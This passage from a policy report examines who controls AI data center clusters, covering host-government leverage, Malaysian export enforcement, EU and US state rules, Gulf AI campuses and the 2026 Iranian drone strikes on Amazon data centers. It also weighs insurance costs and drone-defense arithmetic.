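Changing the operator would shift control between governments, but less than one might expect. If a Malaysian company ran the same cluster, American investigators could not use the CLOUD Act as easily, but the company would need an American license for its chips, which the American operator does not. If Huawei ran the site on its own chips, Washington would lose most of its direct leverage and Beijing would gain a claim over the operator. However, Huawei has few chips to spare, and the United States warned in 2025 that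 using Huawei's most advanced chips anywhere could violate American export rules.

### Does hosting a cluster bring authority?

Supporters of local siting argue that a host government's authority is the hardest to escape, because a company needs land, water, electricity and staff to run a cluster and cannot move it quickly. The host can make inspection a condition of the permit, when the company most wants its approval. Local clusters may also remain available if a foreign government cuts off access to those abroad. Gulf governments have bargained with Washington over such terms.

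Host governments have already used these powers successfully, but mostly to regulate buildings. The cases in Johor and Cerrillos did not concern what the computers were for. To regulate training, a state would need to know which customers were using how many chips, and Malaysia had to request that information from Washington.

Skeptics reply that foreign operators and chips leave the host country with little usable authority. Malaysia's experience in November supports them. Two days before Washington released its rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stopped. After the release, the trade minister told operators to comply, and the government prepared to notify 117 approved projects. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data center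 and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, and some of those projects depended on Chinese customers.

The episode also showed that Washington needs Malaysian officials to find missing chips, because it has few inspectors in the country. The November rule is meant to secure their help by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with measures that include import restrictions and a worse export status. Malaysia can bargain over this help, but its dependence on American chips limits how far it can push.

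A host government therefore has strong power to stop activity at a cluster but little power to use the cluster or find out what happens inside. A registration law, local custody of encryption keys and trained inspectors would narrow this gap. None of these requires a domestic operator, but the government would have to secure them in law or in the contract before other countries were competing for the project.

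Hawkins and colleagues point out that a country attracting data centers makes its computing supply more secure, but also takes on their demand for energy, water and land and their effects on people nearby. Debates about sovereignty often omit these burdens. In Johor, residents live with them whether or not the government gains any say over the AI.

### Ownership rules in Europe

European policymakers have tried to close the gap by regulating who owns the operator. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four sovereignty tiers, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location for more sensitive infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press. It aims to keep non-European companies from running the cloud for the most sensitive work. In March 2026, the chief executives of 25 European cloud companies asked for tests of ownership and "effective control" like those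 in the EU's defense fund (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026). Their companies would gain business from such a rule, but their legal argument could still be right.

The United States has no nationality claim over a European company with no American parent, but that does not rule out a claim based on the company's chips. Nor does European ownership protect a company from every foreign court. In the Canadian case King v. OVH, police wanted customer records that OVH, a French cloud company, held on servers outside Canada. OVH argued that French law forbade it to hand them over except through official channels between governments. In September 2025, an Ontario court ordered it to comply anyway, reasoning that the company did business in Canada.

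The case concerned account records, not AI training, and a Canadian court cannot send officers into a French data center. But OVH has a Canadian business it could lose. A European operator that wants to be beyond the reach of American courts may therefore have to stay out of the American market, which would make it harder to grow large enough to compete.

The main objection to strict sovereignty rules is their cost. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* argues that a country does not need a sovereign cloud to have sovereign AI, and criticizes demands for full operational control and majority local ownership. The World Bank notes that computing is easy to trade across borders and advises governments to weigh the costs before promoting domestic data centers. It estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. That figure can support either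 side, since it shows that countries can easily buy computing from abroad but depend heavily on one country for it.

American cloud companies offer a compromise in which the customer's data stays in the country and local staff run more of the system. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, surveyed such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. Local storage alone would not meet that definition. A contract that gave local staff the keys and the power to keep the system running without the parent company would come closer, although the parent could still withhold updates.

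Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on at each level, uses several suppliers and makes it easy to switch between them. This is more realistic for most countries than owning everything, because few have companies that can build clusters and almost none can make the chips. The approach is weakest for advanced chips, because it would not protect a country whose suppliers all need licenses from the same government.

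### American states

AI laws in the United States mostly regulate the developer rather than the data center. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the computers are. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, has to follow it for models trained at New Carlisle, Indiana. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Under that wording, either training a model on a cluster in New York or offering it to customers there could bring it within the law.

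The Constitution limits how much a state can burden trade with other states, so a developer could challenge a state law that applies to AI training in other states. The outcome is hard to predict, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that set conditions for pork from farms in other states.

States that host clusters still have powers like Malaysia's over permits and electricity. But a state that tried to regulate training only within its borders would have little effect on AI, because the developer could train the model in another state and sell it to the same customers.

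## The Gulf as a case: agreements, attacks and the cost of protection

Slow grid connections and local opposition in the United States have pushed some AI companies to look abroad. Gulf governments offer them cheap energy, land, quick approvals and investment. In May 2025, while visiting the region, President Trump announced agreements to build very large clusters of American chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Ten months later, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain.

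### What the governments agreed

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the original plan at 5 GW on 10 square miles. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will cost $30 billion. Khazna, a G42 company, constructs the buildings, and Oracle is to provide the cloud service. Under the plan, OpenAI was to be a major tenant.

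The Saudi project belongs to Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* (Atalan) gives its target as about 6 GW by 2034. Nvidia planned to ship Humain 18,000 advanced chips for a 500 MW site. The chips would draw about 38 MW, less than a tenth of the site's capacity, if each used the 2.1 kW that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2.

Both projects depend on American permission to buy chips. The Biden administration stopped the sales in late 2023 because of Saudi and Emirati links to China, according to *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, *Foreign Policy*, 2025). The Trump administration allowed them again with conditions, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers. In late 2025 Washington approved Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, provided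 that both met strict security and reporting rules, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*.

| | UAE–US AI Campus | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | 5 GW, starting with 1 GW | About 6 GW by 2034 |
| Lead company | G42, under the national security adviser | Humain, under the Saudi sovereign wealth fund |
| Main American partners | OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco | Nvidia, Qualcomm, Amazon |
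| Conditions for chips | Cut AI ties with China, invest in US data centers, meet security and reporting rules | Phase out Huawei equipment, meet security and reporting rules |
| Progress by late 2026 | Buildings for the first 200 MW finished | Construction begun, more investors sought |

### What exists by late 2026

In December Khazna announced that it had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 MW and was starting to test their equipment before use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The 200 MW is 4% of the planned campus. The developer will also deliver a 100 MW data center in Ajman, another emirate, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Construction crews had kept working through the war after the companies took steps to protect them, the Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* (2026) reports.

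The other 4 GW may be built very differently from the original plan. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan, and four of them said the capacity would probably be spread across a network of sites around the country. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, though it keeps the details under review. Reuters could not establish how far the redesign had gone or what it would cost.

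OpenAI, the campus's best-known prospective customer, had still not signed a lease, according to a September report in *The Wall Street Journal* cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. It was due to take 1 GW, which is 20% of the campus and as much as the whole first phase. The war or a disagreement over price or terms may explain the delay. Even so, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November on energy, investment and public services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a stake in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

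Humain has broken ground in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, according to the Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration*. In September, Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and said its plans were on schedule. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for about 80 MW, and 6 GW would cost $180 billion.

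### Who has the stronger hand once the money is spent

Before a company builds anything, it can compare offers and leave. Once it has paid for a site it can't move, the host government can demand better terms. Political scientists call this the obsolescing bargain, and their classic example is oil.

Suppose a foreign company spends $30 billion on a cluster that will earn $10 billion a year for five years after running costs. Before construction, the company would refuse any deal in which the host took more than $4 billion a year, because it could not recover its $30 billion. After construction, if it could recover none of that money by leaving, it would do better to pay the host up to $10 billion a year than to abandon the site. If it could remove the chips and sell them for $10 billion, the limit would fall to $8 billion a year. The host's power therefore depends on how much of the investment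 the company could take away.

In the first half of the twentieth century, British and American oil companies worked in the Middle East under concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights over land. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these concessions with the "sovereign AI" packages that technology companies now sell to governments. Oil contracts gradually gave producing countries more authority, and new forms of contract replaced the concessions in the 1970s.

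But the history Yew and colleagues tell is mainly a warning to host governments. Those that nationalized their oil still relied on foreign expertise, because foreign oil companies had trained local workers to run particular machines but kept engineering and research elsewhere. A government that could not examine a company's operations had little more than token authority over it. A state that seized an AI cluster, like Malaysia in the Johor example, could have the same difficulty.

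Clusters also give the host less leverage than oil fields do. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, while a developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so a host that tried to pressure the operator would hold an asset worth less every year, and Washington could block replacements.

In the Gulf, much of the money at risk is the host's own. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, notes that Gulf states often provide a project's capital to reduce the American companies' risk. G42 has put up buildings it can't move, while a tenant that hasn't signed a lease can still bargain or leave.

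The host would gain leverage if American developers came to need the capacity. At present, 200 MW is about 1% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database, and losing it would barely slow any developer. Developers would find it much harder to do without a finished 5 GW campus where frontier models were being trained. CSIS expects an unequal mutual dependence, with Washington relying on Gulf energy to expand quickly and the Gulf relying on American technology. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, says the United States uses chips and cloud access to align Gulf governments with its security policy, but that this leverage is fragile if the sites are not protected.

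### Brookings' four risks

Brookings, a Washington think tank, has begun a project on which AI facilities the United States should allow abroad. Its August paper sets out four risks. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the project, and Google would have to follow any rules that resulted from it. Brookings says the views are the authors' alone.

Theft and sabotage come first on its list. Spies or insiders could copy model weights, steal chips or tamper with a system. A thief could smuggle an Nvidia H100 much more easily than a Cerebras processor. In the UAE the concern is mainly China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that China is the country's largest non-oil trading partner and that Sheikh Tahnoun has cultivated ties with Beijing. G42 has sold its stakes in some Chinese firms and removed Huawei equipment, which lowers the risk, but it is still unclear whom the company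 would favor in a crisis. American sites face spies too, so the added risk depends on how much easier theft would be in the Gulf than in the United States.

Another risk is the host's legal power over the operator. Gulf governments have proposed "digital embassies", where a foreign government's data would stay under that government's own law. CSIS sees these as a way around regulatory hurdles. Nobody has tested whether they would hold up in a dispute with the state that controls access to the site and its power supply.

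The third risk is long-term dependency. Besides the leverage already described, Brookings warns that the United States might take on new military commitments to defend the sites, much as Taiwan's chip factories give it an interest in the island.

Physical attack differs from the other three risks because no agreement with the host government can remove it. The government in Abu Dhabi can promise not to read an operator's data, but it doesn't control what Iran does. Brookings leaves estimates of how likely each of the four risks is to later papers.

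### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE before sunrise on March 1. A strike close to a third data center, in Bahrain, damaged it the same morning. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

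*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. In April a second disruption took Amazon's whole Bahrain cloud region offline.

Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of buildings meant to fail independently, so a customer who keeps copies in two zones can survive the loss of one. This protects against a fire or a broken power line, but not against attacks that hit several zones. In September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, because damage to multiple zones had exceeded what its design could withstand. In the UAE, one of three zones had permanently lost the data stored only there, and Amazon was still working on the other two. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports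 that most customers had moved before the losses became permanent. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story, reported that the sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes.

Iranian statements go further than the confirmed damage.

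| Event in 2026 | What Amazon or outside reports describe | What Iranian sources claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, UAE | Drones directly hit two data centers | Part of an effort to learn how such sites support enemy forces |
| March 1, Bahrain | A drone strike close by damaged one data center | Iran targeted this site deliberately |
| April, Bahrain | A second zone failed and the region went offline | |
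| Months later, Bahrain | Cruise missiles hit the site, according to Tom's Hardware | State media say the site was "destroyed" |

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE sites, since its drones were fairly precise and a data center is a large target. The claim about Bahrain in March is harder to judge, because a near miss and a strike on a neighboring site would leave the same damage. "Destroyed" is also stronger than Amazon's statement, which confirms that the data cannot be recovered but not that every building is gone.

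Amazon's buildings held ordinary cloud services and Stargate UAE was still under construction, so no frontier cluster has been attacked. But Iran has threatened them. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate site, and two people confirmed to Reuters that the location, near an air base that hosts American troops, was correct. In October *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, repeated the threat. The $2 trillion matches the investment pledges from Trump's 2025 tour, most of which have not yet produced buildings. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that in late November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened data centers again if American strikes resumed.

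### Who bore the cost

Residents lost services that many had no reason to connect with Amazon. During the war, people could not use their banking apps and businesses could not take payments. Amazon's direct customers had to find computing elsewhere, and those without copies outside the damaged zones permanently lost their data. Atalan reports that within a couple of weeks, Indian data center companies received inquiries for up to 500 MW of capacity, some from Gulf clients looking for a safer location.

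Amazon has to replace the buildings and machines, and it is losing business while its cloud regions are down. Other companies had smaller losses. In Dubai, fragments from an interception hit an Oracle building.

Host governments paid for the air defenses. Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, according to figures Soliman cites. RUSI lists depleting interceptor stocks among Iran's likely aims. An interceptor used to protect a data center cannot also protect an airport or an apartment block, so people who live nearby face more risk even when the defense succeeds.

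The risk of another war will cost insurers and their customers money before any attack happens. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the American power company Constellation, asks "Who's going to insure a $20 billion facility" if a $5,000 drone can take it out. Constellation sells electricity to data centers in the United States and benefits if they stay there, but his question is fair because ordinary property insurance usually excludes war.

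MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf* reports that the March strikes affected three of the region's 233 data centers, or 1.3%. If an insurer expected one such month every year and treated each hit as a total loss, it would need a premium of roughly $260 million a year to cover a $20 billion site, before its own costs and profit. The real premium could be much lower, because wars don't happen every year and most hits don't destroy a whole site. It could also be much higher for a well-known campus with American links, since Iran did not choose its targets at random.

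### Did military use make the sites targets?

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames American policy for the targeting. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint. The article argues that Washington required Gulf governments to choose American technology over Chinese in exchange for chips, then used the same commercial cloud for war. News reports had described American forces using Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets. G42 was one of two non-American firms on Iran's list of targets. The Gulf states had not explicitly endorsed the war and had privately voiced concern about it.

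This argument is weakest where it moves from Amazon's cloud in general to the particular buildings. Amazon runs Claude in many regions, and Kahn reports that nobody outside knows whether the strikes affected any American military work. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know either. It offers other reasons for the choice of targets, which could all apply at once. The strikes frightened investors, embarrassed American technology companies whose shares support the US stock market, and disrupted daily life. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) likewise describes a strategy of inflicting economic pain in response to military might.

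On that evidence, an American brand and a location in a country with American bases were enough to make a data center an attractive target. Military use gave Iran a justification and may have affected which companies it listed. Moving military work out of Gulf data centers would therefore remove that justification for attacking them, but probably not the motive.

The law gives operators little protection in practice. Under the laws of war, RUSI explains, an army may attack a data center only if it does military work and the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Outsiders can't tell whether a cloud site does military work, because providers don't publish customer lists and can shift work between regions within moments. Even a site that did host American or Israeli military work would not automatically have been a lawful target, given how many civilians relied on it. RUSI adds that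 American and Israeli forces have attacked digital infrastructure in Iran.

Microsoft's president has called for international rules to protect civilian data centers much as hospitals are. Such rules would be credible only if companies kept military customers out of the protected buildings and let someone verify it. Doing so would be expensive for firms that sell the same cloud services to armies and banks.

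### Safer territory or the Gulf?

Before the war, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had warned about drones and Gulf data centers in an article with Chris Chivvis, as Marks recalls in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*. In the 2025 essay, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy mostly worried about leaks to China and a new dependency like the one on Middle Eastern oil. They argued that American companies should not build their largest and most sophisticated clusters in the Gulf, and that Emirati firms should get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. Companies that could not find power at home could build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) extends the argument to a shared effort among democracies.

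Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, replies that the war changed none of the reasons for building in the Gulf. Its states have patient capital and cheap energy, and they are close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. Soliman points to Taiwan, whose chip industry grew under decades of Chinese threats. He also cites Brookfield, an investment firm that is going ahead with a $20 billion partnership in Qatar.

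Those delays would matter for interactive chat but not for training. Soliman's geographic argument therefore supports data centers that serve nearby users, while Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy object mainly to the largest and most advanced clusters. They would allow American companies to build some Gulf data centers with partners such as G42, so the disagreement is about concentrating several gigawatts there.

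On that narrower question, the evidence since March favors caution. Taiwan's factories grew under threat, but nobody has bombed them. Canada and Norway also have cheap energy, and they are not under missile attack. Soliman's evidence that Gulf leaders will not slow down comes largely from Gulf officials, who would be unlikely to tell investors otherwise. He is right that the projects have survived, as the finished buildings in Abu Dhabi show. But the UAE's planners are reportedly giving up the single giant campus, and Soliman himself recommends against putting gigawatts in one cluster.

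His argument also depends on the war staying limited. He concedes that Iranian attacks on Gulf power plants would pose a much greater risk, because cheap electricity is the region's main selling point.

### What hardening can do against cheap drones

Data center security has mostly meant fences, cameras and guards, which keep out intruders on the ground. Drones do not need to reach the chips to shut down data centers. "If you knock out some of the chillers you can take them fully offline," Winter-Levy told the *Financial Times*.

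The UAE is considering blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. These measures do more to protect the servers than to keep them running. Even a buried 1 GW cluster needs a substation, power lines, and outdoor fans or cooling towers to release about 1 GW of heat, so an attack on that equipment could idle chips that concrete had protected. Spare coolers placed well apart would force an attacker to hit several targets at once.

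Active defenses, such as interceptors and jamming equipment, are meant to stop drones before they arrive. Soliman reports that 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones got through, which gives the defenses a success rate of 93% against missiles and 95% against drones. He takes this as evidence that defending data centers is feasible. But an attacker can send more than one drone. If each has the same independent chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one of *n* drones reaches the site is 1 − *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the share intercepted.

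| Drones sent at one site | At least one gets through, 95% intercepted | At least one gets through, 99% intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 45 | 90% | 36% |

At Dominguez's price, 45 drones cost $225,000. The long-range drones Iran used probably cost several times more, but that is still little compared with a $20 billion site. A real swarm could also succeed more often than the table suggests by exhausting the interceptors. Brookings gives no calculation but also warns that hardening may not hold against a sustained swarm of cheap drones. Still, raising the interception rate from 95% to 99% would force an attacker to send about five times as many drones for the same chance of a hit.

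Spreading the campus over many sites limits the damage from any one attack. If the UAE split 5 GW evenly among ten sites, losing one would remove a tenth of the capacity. But it would have to defend ten sites instead of one, and people near each site would live beside a possible target. Their interests do not appear in the published accounts of the redesign.

The cheapest protection is a copy stored elsewhere. Customers who had backups outside the region kept their data, and a developer could protect a partly trained model the same way. Storing copies abroad conflicts with the wish to keep national data at home. RUSI observes that Amazon's remedy was to move customers out of the conflict area, which a strict localization law would have forbidden. Ukraine kept its digital public services running under Russian attack by relying on computing outside its borders.

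Governments have not settled who should pay for the rest. In Soliman's two models, a state either puts air defenses around each cluster and counts them in the project's cost, or relies on the national system that guards cities and bases. Defending a whole country is usually more expensive, and the public pays for it. If the operator's rent does not include its share, taxpayers subsidize the data center, much as ratepayers do when a utility spreads the cost of new lines. Atalan proposes that Gulf states back up one another's services. This would be cheaper than missiles but would fail if a war reached several of them at once, as this one did.

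### What one war can establish

The strikes showed several things that analysts had only been able to guess at. A state will openly attack commercial data centers, a few drones can disable them, and a cloud company with Amazon's resources may need more than six months to restore service. The strikes also showed that separate zones within one small country can fail together.

The attacks are much weaker evidence of how likely future attacks are. Iran was under heavy bombardment, its targets were a short flight away, and American bases were nearby. None of those conditions applies to a cluster in Norway or Malaysia today, but operators plan for decades and can't rule them out over that time. The March count also dates from before any frontier cluster was running in the region. A completed 5 GW campus might be attacked far more than a cloud site, or it might get protection that Amazon's buildings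 never had.

The Gulf attacks are a better guide to how U.S. data centers could be damaged than to how likely an attack on them is. U.S. centers have the same exposed chillers and substations, and Axios reports that earlier drone scares showed how poorly prepared suburbs are. But no enemy has fired on U.S. centers, and distance protects them from Iranian drones, though not from hackers or saboteurs. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, expects that as armies rely on drones and other robots, they will try to strike the distant computing centers that control those machines.

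The American sites are also more concentrated. According to Defense.info, the largest cluster is a few miles from the Pentagon. Grid operators have warned that the power system was never designed for the sudden loss of one massive facility. An attack that suddenly cut off a gigawatt of demand could disturb the power supply of everyone on the same grid, including households that had never used the facility's services.
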